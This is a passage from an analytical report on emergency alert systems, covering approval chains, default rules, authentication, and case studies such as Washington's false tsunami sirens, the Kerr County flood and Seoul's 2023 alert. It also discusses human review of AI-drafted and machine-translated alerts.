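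| Deadline to acknowledge | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Deadline to decide | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | Types in the alert level for this coast | The same | The same |
| Next recipient | Deputy | Director | None; the default applies |

Both deadlines start when the system calls that person, so the whole ladder takes at most 30 minutes. If nobody has decided by then and a tsunami warning for this coast is in force, the software sounds the sirens. If there is no such warning, the software leaves the sirens off and keeps calling all three people. A change in the coast's alert level restarts the ladder, but the default applies no later than the end of the review window.

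Each recipient is a named person on that shift, because everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with a message sent to a shared inbox. Acknowledging and deciding have separate deadlines because an officer might confirm receipt and then spend 20 minutes on the phone to a worried mayor before deciding. Officers type in the alert level instead of clicking "OK", which takes a few seconds longer but requires them to find the one fact the decision depends on.

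The outcome can depend on the information on the screen. On 16 July 2025, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake near Sand Point, Alaska, led to a tsunami warning for an area ending at Unimak Pass, just short of the town of Unalaska. According to KBBI's *State emergency officials mistakenly told Unalaska to evacuate after mid-July earthquake* (2025), the town asked the state's emergency operations centre whether the warning covered it. Someone there tried to work out the boundaries from a map and wrongly answered yes. Local officials had noticed that the national map did not match, but the state told them the warning stood. The town sounded its sirens, and the evacuation lasted a little over an hour.

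A state spokesman told KBBI that tsunami messages identify "geographic areas and not communities", so staff have to translate them "on the fly". Software could do this in advance, using a list of the towns inside each boundary. The escalation ladder should also name someone to call when two official sources disagree. But Unalaska was much closer to its earthquake than Washington is to Alaska. It had little time and no quick answer, so evacuating first and checking later was defensible.

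### Sending or withholding by default

The default determines what happens when no one on the escalation ladder responds. An agency can choose it by comparing the harm from each kind of failure.

Suppose that over many years software proposes 100 alerts, of which 30 concern a real hazard, and that nobody answers in time in 5 per cent of cases. On average, the system will fail to send 1.5 real warnings if it withholds by default, and will send 3.5 false alerts if it sends by default. With the earlier values of 20 for the benefit of a timely warning and 1 for the harm of a false one, withholding loses 30 units of benefit, while sending does 3.5 units of harm. If only two of the 100 proposals are real, withholding loses 2 units and sending does 4.9 units of harm. The system should therefore apply the same threshold to an unanswered proposal as to any other decision to send, using the evidence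 it has when the deadline passes.

Sensible defaults for the main hazards might look like this:

| Hazard | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Send | No time for review |
| Tsunami from a nearby fault | Send | Waves can arrive within minutes |
| Flood on a steep stream | Send | A ladder could outlast the review window |
| Individual thunderstorm | Send, with staff watching | Short lead time, and a false alert rarely causes an evacuation |
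| Tsunami from across the ocean | Follow the official alert level for that coast | Hours for review, and a needless evacuation is costly |
| Flood on a large river, or a widespread storm | Withhold at first | A day or more to find someone |

For slow hazards, withholding an alert by default is safe only while there is still time to reach someone who can decide. A flood system might hold an alert for the first 12 hours, then send it automatically if the forecast still meets the trigger rule and the review window is about to close. Fiji's manually triggered tsunami sirens have no such fallback. Relying on a person is reasonable for a wave from across the Pacific, but after an earthquake close to the islands, any human delay reduces the time left to evacuate.

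### Automatic activation in J-ALERT and in the United States

In Japan, the automatic step comes after the decision to warn. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency runs J-ALERT, which sends urgent warnings to municipalities by satellite and land line. The Japan Meteorological Agency supplies the earthquake, tsunami and volcano warnings, and the Cabinet Secretariat supplies the missile warnings. A receiver in each municipality then switches on outdoor loudspeakers without waiting for local staff. For some less urgent messages, the municipality can choose whether the loudspeakers start automatically.

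Officials in Tokyo may still have decided to issue the warning, as they do for missiles. J-ALERT removes the wait for someone in each town hall to relay it, which matters most at night and in small towns with nobody on duty. But local staff have no chance to catch a mistake made higher up or during transmission.

In May 2018, a tsunami test in Alaska activated the Emergency Alert System, which sends official warnings to television and radio stations. Insurance Journal (2018) quoted a National Weather Service spokeswoman as saying that the US tsunami warning centre had sent the test message with the correct code. A system along the transmission route then retransmitted the message in a shortened form, without the code that marked it as a test, so the receiving equipment handled it as a real warning. At the time, the agency could not explain why the code had disappeared.

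Automatic receivers also limit how much an agency can change its vocabulary. Washington Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute over the word "advisory". The National Weather Service issues a tsunami advisory for strong currents and waves of 1 to 3 feet, and a warning for higher waves that flood the land. Only a warning triggers phone alerts, broadcast interruptions and sirens. In 2021 the service decided to drop "advisory" from its messages because research on weather alerts had found that many people misunderstood the word.

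If the advisory disappeared, any coast that expected waves above 1 foot would get a full warning, and people might evacuate for waves that would not reach past the beach. The service then proposed, as one alternative, a second kind of warning for beaches and boats. But automatic sirens and phone alerts probably could not tell the codes for the two warnings apart, according to the Washington Emergency Management Division. A forecaster who reads both messages would see the difference at once, but the automatic systems might sound for the lesser warning or, if engineers adjusted them badly, stay silent for the greater one.

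### The Washington sirens of 29 November 2026

Washington State has more than 120 tsunami sirens along its outer and inner coasts. The Washington Emergency Management Division can activate them by satellite from an operations centre staffed around the clock, and local agencies can activate their own by radio. According to *Washington State Tsunami Siren Network* (2023), by division staff Amos and Tappero, the state sounds the sirens only when Washington itself is under a tsunami warning. Local agencies may sound theirs at any time, but they usually wait for a warning too.

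On the evening of Sunday 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Buldir Island in the western Aleutians. The National Tsunami Warning Center's first bulletin warned the Aleutians from Samalga Pass to Attu, along with the Pribilof Islands, according to Semana's *Se registra terremoto de 7,4 cerca de las costas de Alaska* (2026). The centre was then still assessing the risk to the rest of the US and Canadian Pacific coast, and it never issued a warning for Washington.

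The most detailed timeline comes from *The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*, a post on a resident's blog, seagullsentinal, so the times are approximate.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:07 p.m. | The earthquake strikes |
| About 7:25 p.m. | Sirens start along the coast, as far north as Birch Bay, near the Canadian border |
| About 7:50 p.m. | The sirens stop |
| 8:03 p.m. | The state posts that there is no tsunami threat |
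| 9:18 p.m. | Pacific County posts an explanation |

The sirens wailed and then played a recorded message in English and Spanish that began, "The National Weather Service has issued a tsunami warning." The warning was for the Aleutian Islands in Alaska, but the recording named no place and told anyone in a coastal area to move to higher ground or inland.

Karina Shagren, a spokesperson for the division, said staff with good intentions "saw the warning and activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning" (OPB, *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, 2026). Pacific County's emergency agency said the state had activated every siren in the network. The state has not said publicly who made the decision, whether anyone else approved it, or what the staff could see on their screens.

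In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000 people, traffic came to a standstill. One resident told KIRO 7 that she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over space on the road (*False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026). Another said he could not understand the announcement, although it repeated many times. In Ilwaco, city councillor Matt Lessnau heard reports of minor collisions and told OPB that the mistake had put lives at risk. The blogger, who evacuated on the Long Beach Peninsula, saw fast but orderly driving, so conditions may have differed from road to road.

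Hannah Cleverly, a Grays Harbor County emergency official, said her office learned of the activation when the public did, according to Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026). Emergency call centres had to answer many calls about the false alarm that night. In 2018, more than 50 local, state and federal emergency managers had rehearsed their response to a distant tsunami, including who should be told what at each stage, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

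#### How much time the staff had

The state had recently published a model of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska. OPB noted that even in that scenario, coastal towns such as Westport and Long Beach would have more than three hours before the first waves arrived. The Aleutian earthquake was far weaker, and any wave from it would have taken longer to arrive because it was much farther away.

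Assuming a cautious three hours, with five minutes for delivery and an hour for evacuation, the staff could have waited until about 9 p.m. to sound the sirens. If evacuation took two hours, which is plausible given the traffic in Ocean Shores, they could have waited until about 8 p.m. They sounded the sirens at about 7:25, some 18 minutes after the earthquake. They could easily have called the tsunami centre first to ask whether the warning included Washington.

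The staff may have been thinking of a different hazard. The Cascadia subduction zone, a 700-mile fault off the coast, could send a tsunami onto Washington's outer beaches within minutes, and officials have trained residents for it for years. A woman in Hoquiam who took her children up a hill told Focal News that people have ten minutes to reach high ground after the siren sounds. Her haste would have been right for a Cascadia tsunami, but the sirens use the same sound and recording for both hazards, so listeners can't tell whether they have ten minutes or three hours.

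Staff had handled earlier events more patiently. During a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Alaska, they stayed in contact with the tsunami centre throughout, according to Washington Emergency Management Division's *Tsunami risk highlighted after Alaska 8.2 earthquake*. After the Russian earthquake of July 2025, state and local agencies assessed the threat and then used phone alerts, email, social media and broadcasts, according to The Daily World's *Washington coast braced for tsunami* (2025). The state therefore already had a workable procedure for a distant earthquake.

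#### What might have prevented it

In the Washington case, human review failed. Although the written rule was clear and the review window was long, people with the authority to decide still sounded the sirens. An automatic rule that checked the warning's area would have kept the sirens silent.

The simplest remedy is to have the software block a statewide activation unless the official warning includes Washington, with an exception for local earthquakes. Staff who have just felt several minutes of strong shaking should be able to sound the sirens without waiting for a message from Alaska, which might not get through. A button marked "local earthquake" could allow this, and someone responding to a distant event would have to make an obviously false statement to use it. County agencies would keep their own radio controls.

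Remote activation of tsunami sirens is useful because a coastal official may have to flee before reaching a switch, and the national analysis lists it among its high priorities. But with remote activation, one mistake can set off every siren on the coast, so it would also help to activate them county by county when there is time.

The same analysis, which the division prepared with other coastal states and territories, recommends standard procedures for activating sirens, more training for duty officers in alert decisions, and clarifying or removing the phrase "danger still being evaluated" from tsunami messages. These recommendations apply to the whole country, but all three closely fit the events of 29 November. A bulletin that warns one area and leaves another under evaluation can lead a hurried reader to assume the worst. A message such as "No warning is in force for Washington; next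 update at 7:45" would give the duty officer something definite to act on.

The division apologised and promised an after-action review of its decisions. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the review would also examine how staff had used the alert systems. A search found no published results from the review, and without them it is impossible to say whether the main cause was training, the wording of the bulletin, the design of the controls or pressure to act fast.

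### Alerts that software drafts or translates

In Mauritania, a flood-warning system called HydroMet AI drafts alerts for officials to approve. The only detailed account found comes from the company that built it for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). PANEOTECH's *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Public Safety* (2026) describes a process with these steps:

1. A prediction engine calculates a risk score and drafts an alert.
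2. The software adds an explanation of the score and recommended actions for farmers and the authorities.
3. Authorised staff at the national weather office and the civil security directorate review the draft and can edit it.
4. They choose the channels and recipients, then authorise the alert. Without this step, the system cannot send it by text message, WhatsApp, email or any other channel.
5. The system records each step.

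The company says it trained officials and community representatives in the towns of Kaédi and Rosso in January 2026, before the system issued any live alerts. A search found no UNDP or government document that confirms how the approval step works in practice, and no figures on how many drafts officials have changed, rejected or left unanswered.

PANEOTECH argues that critical alerts should never go out automatically, because the public can hold an institution to account but not an algorithm. The policy is reasonable for floods in the Senegal River valley, since a large river usually leaves officials enough time to read a draft. The argument is weaker as a general rule, because an institution can also answer for an automatic system it chose to run, as USGS had to after the false ShakeAlert alert of December 2025. A ban on automatic sending would also make nearly every earthquake alert useless.

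The account also gives no deadline for approval and names no substitute if the authorised officials are away. A system that can never send without approval withholds warnings by default, so those two details determine how often a real flood warning arrives late. The company does recognise that officials who don't understand a prediction may approve whatever the software proposes.

Software that drafts alerts can give officers more time to check them. Suppose an officer needs eight minutes to write a flood alert, and software drafts one in a few seconds. If the officer then spends three minutes checking the place names, times and instructions against the forecast, the alert goes out about five minutes earlier. The software saves no time if its draft is so unreliable that the officer has to rewrite it.

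Translation is harder to supervise, because the duty officer may not read the language. Software could translate "move inland" as "stay indoors", and nobody on the shift would notice. Human translators can instead prepare standard sentences in advance, with gaps for the place, time and hazard. Software then only has to fill the gaps, and an officer can check the names and numbers without knowing the language. Washington's sirens already use a fixed Spanish recording, but a gap for the place name would have made the mistake of 29 November easier to spot.

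The US National Weather Service has gone further, using translation software from Lilt since 2023. In April 2025 it paused the automatic translations because the contract had lapsed, then resumed them later that month. During such a gap, people who do not read English can miss a warning that their neighbours receive on time. An agency that relies on machine translation needs a fallback, and the prepared sentences would work as one.

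There is little published evidence on how well AI-drafted alerts work. The tests of the Swiss thunderstorm model covered only detection. A search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compared the wording of AI-drafted public alerts with alerts officials wrote, or that timed officials as they checked the drafts. A useful trial would give duty officers a mix of correct drafts and drafts with a wrong town, a missing instruction or an outdated arrival time, then count the errors that got through and the minutes each check took. It would also include some drafts that nobody approved before the deadline.

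## Who may send an alert and who must approve it

After checking a draft alert, an officer still needs the authority to decide on a warning and an account on the system that sends it to the public. Often one person has the authority and another has the account. A mayor may have the legal power to order an evacuation but no password, while a dispatcher may have the password but need a supervisor's permission to use it. If the dispatcher can't reach the supervisor, the alert is delayed even though the equipment works and an operator is present.

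### From statute to individual account

Authority usually starts in a statute and passes to an agency, then to a named role, then to a person with a login. New Zealand's chain is unusually well documented. Its Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002 makes a national director responsible for warnings. Under the National Emergency Management Agency's June 2026 standard for phone alerts, 18 agencies may send them: the National Emergency Management Agency, the police, the fire service and 15 regional civil defence groups. Within the national agency, the director gives designated staff, on duty around the clock, delegated authority to draft, approve and publish alerts, according to the agency's *Official Information Act request relating to the training and skills* (2025). Each sender also needs an account on the live portal, which requires a training certificate.

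In the United States, an elected official typically holds responsibility for public alerts and delegates it to an emergency management agency, according to *Ten Keys to Improving Emergency Alerts, Warnings & Notifications* (2019), guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Texas law gives the role to mayors and to county judges, the chief executives of their counties. They may appoint an emergency management coordinator to assist them, but the law sets no minimum qualifications. Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, told legislators in April 2026 that a person needs only a mayor's or judge's signature to become a coordinator, and that this had to change. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that two bills to change it had failed in 2025.

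Agencies can limit a sender's authority in four ways:

- **Hazard.** New Zealand's agencies may send alerts only within their legal mandates. The fire service might tell people to shelter from a chemical fire, while the national agency would normally send the first tsunami alert.
- **Area.** The New Zealand portal lets each user send alerts only within an assigned area.
- **Channel.** The US National Weather Service can send flash flood warnings to phones, but its river flood warnings do not trigger phone alerts.
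- **Time.** A delegation may apply only during a shift. New Zealand's users must also send at least one practice alert every three months to stay current.

Each limit prevents some misuse, but a hazard can fall outside it. At 3:33 a.m. on 4 July 2025, weather service forecasters used their authority to issue a river flood warning for the Guadalupe River at Kerrville, Texas, but that type of warning could not reach phones. Phones in Kerrville received no alert until a flash flood warning at 5:34 a.m., about 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

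New Zealand reduces boundary problems by letting one agency send an alert on behalf of another. The sending agency remains responsible for checking that the alert meets the criteria, and the message must name both agencies. When a second emergency overlaps the area of a live alert, the new sender must inform the agency that sent the first alert.

### New Zealand's staffing and approval rules

Each New Zealand agency should normally have at least six trained users on the live system. The National Emergency Management Agency bases this number on a rota in which each person is on call one week in four, plus two people to cover leave and unplanned absences. An agency can have fewer if the senior person accountable for its use of the portal justifies the number and has other arrangements in place. Agencies that work in shifts may need more.

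The agency also needs a rota that always includes a sender, because having six accounts does not guarantee that an account holder is awake. It needs people who can use the portal under pressure, too. Staff at the national agency practise more often than the standard requires. Each watch typically runs at least one drill a week, and each person sends one or two simulated alerts a month. Outside experts reassess everyone every three months.

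The standard's 15-minute limit starts when someone decides to issue an alert. Suppose a farmer reports a breached flood bank at 2:00 a.m. The duty officer reaches a controller at 2:40, the controller decides to warn at 2:45, and the alert goes out at 2:58. The agency has met the limit, even though the alert went out 58 minutes after the farmer's report. A second limit on the time from the first credible report to the decision would expose this delay.

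An authorised user may draft and send an alert alone, but a second person should review and authorise it wherever possible. The standard describes two ways to do this.

In an "over the shoulder" review, the duty officer drafts the alert and shows it to the duty controller, in person or by sharing a screen. They check the text and the target area together. The controller confirms that the alert is ready, the officer sends it, and the agency records the decision in its own log. The controller needs current training but no account on the live system.

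In "drafting and reviewing", the duty officer saves the draft in the portal. The controller logs in separately, opens the draft, checks it and sends it. This takes longer if the controller has to find a computer and remember a password, but the controller can examine the draft without the officer explaining it.

The portal has no authorisation workflow, so approval depends on agency procedure. An agency's manual may require two people to issue an alert, but the software lets one person send it. A hurried officer can therefore skip the review, but an officer can also warn of an approaching flood when the controller is absent.

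The phrase "wherever possible" is the weak point, because an officer might try to reach the controller once and send the alert a minute later, or keep trying for half an hour. Agencies must have their own written policy on triggers and approval, and it should state how long the officer tries before sending alone. When someone asked New Zealand's national agency for the decision tree behind the country's phone alert after the Russian earthquake of July 2025, the agency replied that no decision tree or other document set out a rationale. It called the decision straightforward, which is reasonable for a magnitude 8.8 earthquake. Its staff also had templates based on the likelihood of coastal flooding. A marginal case would be harder to decide without a written rule.

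### Permissions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Central Texas

The US federal gateway for public alerts is the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It connects authorised agencies to phones, radio, television and weather radio. To use it, an agency signs an agreement with FEMA and applies for permission to send particular types of alert in a particular area. The gateway authenticates each message before passing it to these channels.

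Authentication confirms who sent a message, but nobody at the gateway checks whether the hazard exists. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General notes that FEMA does not review, change, approve or reject the content of weather service alerts. Reviewing every alert centrally would require staff who knew the local hazard and could respond within minutes at any hour.

Checking content is therefore up to the sending agency. CISA recommends that two operators confirm any alert that will reach a large part of the population, and that someone other than its writer review it. The guidance came out the year after Hawaii's false missile alert, which one employee could send without a second check. CISA also acknowledges that some local agencies have only one or two operators on duty, and wants safeguards that neither delay nor prevent an alert. An agency with one operator at night cannot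 fully satisfy both the review and no-delay recommendations unless it has a reviewer at another site.

In the United Kingdom, central government runs the cell broadcast service, which government bodies and the emergency services can use. A search found no public document that sets out who must approve each alert, how quickly, or what happens if they don't answer. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the UK process is more likely to stop a false alert or delay a real one.

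Local agencies in Central Texas have much more freedom. Warn Central Texas sends texts, emails and calls to people who have signed up in a ten-county region. A regional council manages the system, but local agencies can send messages without consulting it. In May 2026, Austin police told nearly 52,000 residents to shelter in place because of a dangerous person nearby. Some recipients thought the message was a scam, partly because it did not mention Austin. Days later, more than 1,300 people received a message telling them to evacuate immediately, and about an hour later another that lifted a "shelter in place" order. Neither the regional council nor the city's emergency office had seen the alerts beforehand, according to KUT News' *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts*.

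Martin Ritchey, the council's head of emergency communications, defended the arrangement. He said the police have information that the council lacks, and that sending a message late or not at all "can be even worse than sending a bad message". But a template with the sender's name, the place and one clear instruction would have fixed most of the complaints without adding an approver. Consultation can help when there is time. The police coordinated with the city before a later alert about a shooting spree, and Ritchey thought that message struck the right balance.

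| System | Who can send | Second person | Central approval of each alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand phone alerts | 18 agencies, within their mandates and areas | Wherever possible | No, if the alert meets the criteria |
| US federal gateway | Agencies with an agreement and permissions | Recommended by CISA | No, for weather service alerts |
| UK phone alerts | Government bodies and emergency services | No public rule found | No public rule found |
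| Warn Central Texas | Local agencies in ten counties | Up to each agency | No |

### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to approve an alert before it goes out. Suppose 2 per cent of a duty officer's proposed alerts would warn people who face no hazard. A reviewer checks each proposal against the original bulletin and misses one in ten of these mistakes. The share of proposals that become false alerts then falls to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent.

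As with sensors, multiplying the rates is valid only if the checks are independent. Suppose half of the mistakes come from a misleading map that both people use. If the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, 55 per cent of all mistakes get through, and about one proposal in 90 becomes a false alert. A reviewer who looks at the officer's screen while the officer explains the draft is particularly likely to repeat the officer's error. The review would be more independent if the reviewer opened the original bulletin before the draft.

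The second person also has to be available. If the officer can reach the approver only 90 per cent of the time, one alert in ten stalls. If any one of three people can approve, and each is independently available 90 per cent of the time, the chance that none answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In practice, the three may be unavailable at the same time, because they may all be asleep at 4 a.m. or depend on the same phone network. If a network failure cuts off all three in 2 per cent of emergencies, at least one alert in 50 stalls.

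The next table applies these rates to 1,000 proposed alerts, of which 980 are correct and 20 are mistaken. It treats the checks as independent and a stalled alert as one that never goes out. As in the earlier examples, a timely alert counts as a benefit of 20 and a false one as a harm of 1.

| Rule | Correct alerts not sent | False alerts sent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer sends alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
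| One approver, no substitute | 98 | 1.8 | 1,962 |
| Any one of three approvers | About 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Any one of three; the officer sends alone if none answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a single approver, the rule does about a hundred times more harm than having no rule. Adding two substitutes removes almost all of that harm but is still slightly worse than letting the officer act alone. The last rule is clearly the best and is close to New Zealand's approach.

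These figures exclude the harm caused by delay. The last rule saves 18 units compared with an officer who acts alone, but if the review reduces the benefit of each correct alert by just 0.1 per cent, delay causes a total loss of 19.6 units, which more than cancels the saving. A flash-flood alert could lose that much of its benefit within seconds, whereas a five-minute review may do no harm for a distant tsunami, so agencies should set different approval rules for different hazards. They might also require a second person to approve an alert to a whole state but not one to a single valley, since a false alert does more harm when more people receive it.

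### Kerr County, July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas, and left two more missing. The times below come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, except for the time of the firefighter's request, which KSAT (2025) confirmed from dispatch audio.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The weather service sends a flash flood warning to phones in part of the county, including the community of Hunt |
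| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:38 to 3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator twice and the sheriff's office three times, without success |
| 4:03 | The weather service sends a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, for the Hunt area |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks the county to send its own alert to Hunt |
| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office, where staff are too busy to talk for long |
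| 5:10 | The river at Hunt peaks at 37.52 feet |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

The federal warnings did not need county approval, and the first one reached phones 106 minutes before the river at Hunt reached flood stage. But under Texas law, only local officials can order an evacuation. The 1:14 phone message told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or under an evacuation order. The full bulletin at 4:03 told people to seek higher ground at once, but the phone message still omitted that instruction. Someone who read only the phone message would have had to judge whether to flee or wait for an order.

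The firefighter asked whether the county could use CodeRED, its own system for calls and texts, to tell Hunt residents to find higher ground. Although the county had the technical ability to send the message, the dispatcher had no authority to do so and answered, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor."

The officials above the dispatcher were hard to reach. The sheriff and the emergency coordinator later testified that they were asleep when the flood became apparent, and the county judge was out of town, according to the Associated Press' *Kerr County's top leaders were asleep, out of town* (2025). A former county official said some alerts were delayed while officials waited for authorisation (CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*).

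Accounts of the delay differ. Good Morning America reported soon after the flood that the county took nearly six hours to act on the firefighter's request. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that county officials confirmed a 40-minute lag in sending mass warnings at a hearing on 31 July. If the 40 minutes began with the request, the alert went out at about 5:02, eight minutes before the river peaked at Hunt.

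The county had a written plan, signed by the county judge and the mayors of Kerrville and Ingram. It gave the Kerrville police chief primary responsibility for communications, and gave the chief and the county sheriff responsibility for evacuation. If the county judge was absent, the commissioners were to take over in order of seniority. The fire marshal was next in line for the coordinator's role. After a flash flood warning, actions "may include notifying the public about the warning" and evacuating low-lying areas, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

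"May include" leaves the decision open. A line of succession works only if someone notices that an official is missing and calls the next person, and the provisions the committees describe set no time limit for doing so. An escalation ladder with deadlines would have passed the request to the next official within minutes. Better still, the county could have authorised dispatchers in advance to send a prepared "move to higher ground" message whenever the weather service declared a flash flood emergency or a firefighter reported water over a named road.

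Not all the deaths can be blamed on the need for approval. The sheriff testified that two dispatchers handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours. Even an authorised dispatcher might therefore have struggled to send an alert. He also testified that the 1:14 warning had gone out on CodeRED (Ligon). By 4:22 the river had been in flood for more than an hour, and some people could no longer leave safely. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded that Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, had ample opportunity to evacuate after the first warning but failed to do so in time.

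The evidence about approval comes mainly from recordings and testimony, because the inspector general examined the weather service and the legislative committees concentrated on the camp. This evidence establishes that the request stalled, but not how many people a faster alert would have saved.

When the river flooded again in July 2026, the county issued 59 phone alerts through IPAWS and CodeRED, starting at 1:36 a.m., before it activated three sirens. The incoming county judge said the warning system had performed as designed, according to Kerr County Lead. The county had overcome its hesitation, but residents could stop reading alerts if it sends 59 in one flood.

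### Seoul, May 2023

In Seoul, unclear authority led to an alert that the national government had not wanted. On 31 May 2023, North Korea launched a rocket that it said was carrying a satellite. A siren sounded in Seoul at about 6:32 a.m. At 6:41 the city sent a phone message telling people to prepare to evacuate and to let children and the elderly go first, without saying why or where to go. At 7:03 the interior ministry announced that the city had sent the alert by mistake, and at 7:25 the city cancelled it, according to The Korea Times' *North's spy satellite*.

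Seoul and the ministry disagreed over the ministry's instruction that "areas not receiving the alert" issue a warning themselves. City officials took this to include Seoul, but the ministry said it had meant only places within Baengnyeong and Daecheong, two island townships near North Korea, that had not received the original alert (The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City-Ministry of the Interior 'Passing the Buck'*). An official insisted that the ministry had never asked Seoul to send anything (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*). A search found no official investigation report, so both explanations rest on what the city and the ministry told the press.

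The instruction left a decision to local governments without naming which ones should make it. A list of places would have removed the ambiguity. A second approver at city hall might not have helped, because they would have read the same sentence and could easily have made the same mistake. A call to the ministry would have been a more independent check.

With a missile possibly minutes away, the city had some reason to warn people before checking with anyone. But the alert gave no reason and didn't say where to go, so people had little to act on. It caused widespread panic and crashed internet services, according to The Star's *‘Boy who cried wolf’* (2023). People then had two official messages on their phones, one telling them to prepare to evacuate and the other calling that message a mistake (Jun, 2023, *Seoul City takes flak for bungled emergency text alert*). The city left its alert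 in place for 22 minutes after the ministry's retraction. The rules for a shared channel should state which agency has final authority over sending and withdrawing alerts for each hazard.

### Local authority and central control

Local officials often know things a central office does not. During the Kerr County flood, forecasters tried to reach the sheriff's office partly to get a report from the ground to check against their radar. The river's south fork had no gauge upstream of Hunt, but people there could see the water. Local agencies also know which road floods first and which campsite is full, and they must carry out any evacuation. Sending every alert through a distant approver adds a delay and another person who might not answer.

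The main arguments for central control concern staffing and practice. If each of Texas's 254 counties had the six trained users that New Zealand expects of an agency, the state would need 1,524, many in places that rarely issue an alert. New Zealand needs only 108 for its 18 agencies. New Zealand allows council staff to act for the regional groups, but keeps drafting and approval at regional level. A regional office handles more emergencies than a small town does, so its staff get more practice, and it can more easily keep someone on duty overnight.

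Central offices also make mistakes, and these can affect more people. Washington State's operations centre, for example, mistakenly sounded every tsunami siren on its network. In Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, the regional government controlled the phone alert and sent it after the floods had become deadly.

Fewer warnings are missed when either level can send an alert alone than when both must agree. Suppose a county and a regional office each fail to act in 10 per cent of real floods, independently, and each sends one false alert per decade. If either can send alone, they miss only 1 per cent of floods but send two false alerts per decade. If both must agree, the offices send almost no false alerts but miss 19 per cent of floods. For flash floods, where a missed warning is far more harmful than a false one, either office should be able to send an alert alone.

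Where a county and a regional office can both send alerts, the county would normally act first, and the regional office would take over if nobody in the county responded by a set deadline, perhaps two minutes for a flash flood and 20 for a distant tsunami. The regional office would also need the county's templates, maps and list of vulnerable sites in advance, because it can't expect a dispatcher who is answering hundreds of calls to supply them by phone.

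## Authenticating senders and revoking their access

When a regional office takes over from a county that isn't responding, the receiving system has to accept the office's alerts at once and still reject an impostor's. Any check strict enough to stop a forged alert can also block a genuine one.

### What each check proves

If a county sends an evacuation alert for a flooded street through a national gateway, the gateway can make four checks before passing the alert on.

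| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Someone entered a registered user's credentials | Whether that user entered them |
| Digital certificate | An issuing body has linked a public key to a named agency | Whether the agency still controls the matching private key |
| Message signature | The holder of the private key signed exactly this message | Whether the message is true |
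| Permissions | The agency may send this type of alert to this area | Whether the hazard threatens this area |

To sign the message, the county's software reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and encrypts the hash with a private key that only the county holds. The gateway decrypts the hash with the county's matching public key, calculates its own hash from the message it received and compares the two. The hashes differ if anyone has changed even one word in transit.

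In the United States, the federal gateway, IPAWS, holds the public keys of all alert originators and signs every alert it passes on. Equipment at radio and television stations then checks the gateway's signature, according to *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), a proposed rule from the FCC, the federal communications regulator. Stations therefore rely on the gateway to detect when a county's key is no longer safe.

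If a thief steals the county's login and key, the permissions check stops them from sending a tsunami warning to another state, but a false flood alert for the county's own streets passes all four checks. An honest mistake also passes. The staff who sounded Washington's tsunami sirens had authority to use them, and the false ShakeAlert message of December 2025 came from the genuine system.

An alert from a genuine sender can also reach the wrong area. In October 2026, several US broadcasters outside Alaska reported receiving an official test meant only for that state (Langan, 2026, *Station Logs Catch Alaska EAS Test*).

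US stations must reject an alert in the CAP format if its signature is invalid, but they may still broadcast one that has no signature. The FCC left this gap in 2018 because many state and local agencies could not yet sign their alerts. More than 2,000 authorities now use IPAWS, which requires signatures, and the FCC proposes to make stations reject unsigned CAP alerts. The remaining risk is that stations might reject genuine alerts from local systems outside IPAWS until the operators of those systems add signatures.

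### When authentication delays a genuine message

In the 2023 nationwide test, 23 of 20,682 participating stations and other providers, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. That low rate is reassuring, but a scheduled test doesn't reproduce a disaster that cuts internet links. Equipment needs the internet to collect new certificates, which typically last a year.

Certificate renewal can go wrong even in routine operation. In 2019, an IPAWS certificate installed in all the stations' alert equipment was due to expire on 8 November, but its replacement became available only on 28 October. The FCC (2019) recognised that 11 days might not be enough for some stations, whose equipment would then reject alerts as invalid. Radio World's *FEMA Says Expired Digital Certificate Caused Monday’s EAS Test Error* describes a weekly test that failed because a certificate had expired.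 A similar problem had occurred in 2023, when FEMA said that alerts from local and state authorities were unaffected.

Receiving equipment could treat a mismatched hash differently from an expired certificate. A mismatched hash means that the message is corrupt or forged, so the equipment should reject it. An expired certificate with a matching hash more often means that someone missed a renewal. A grace period of a few days, with an alarm to the station's engineer, would let those alerts through, but it should not apply to a certificate that the issuer has revoked.

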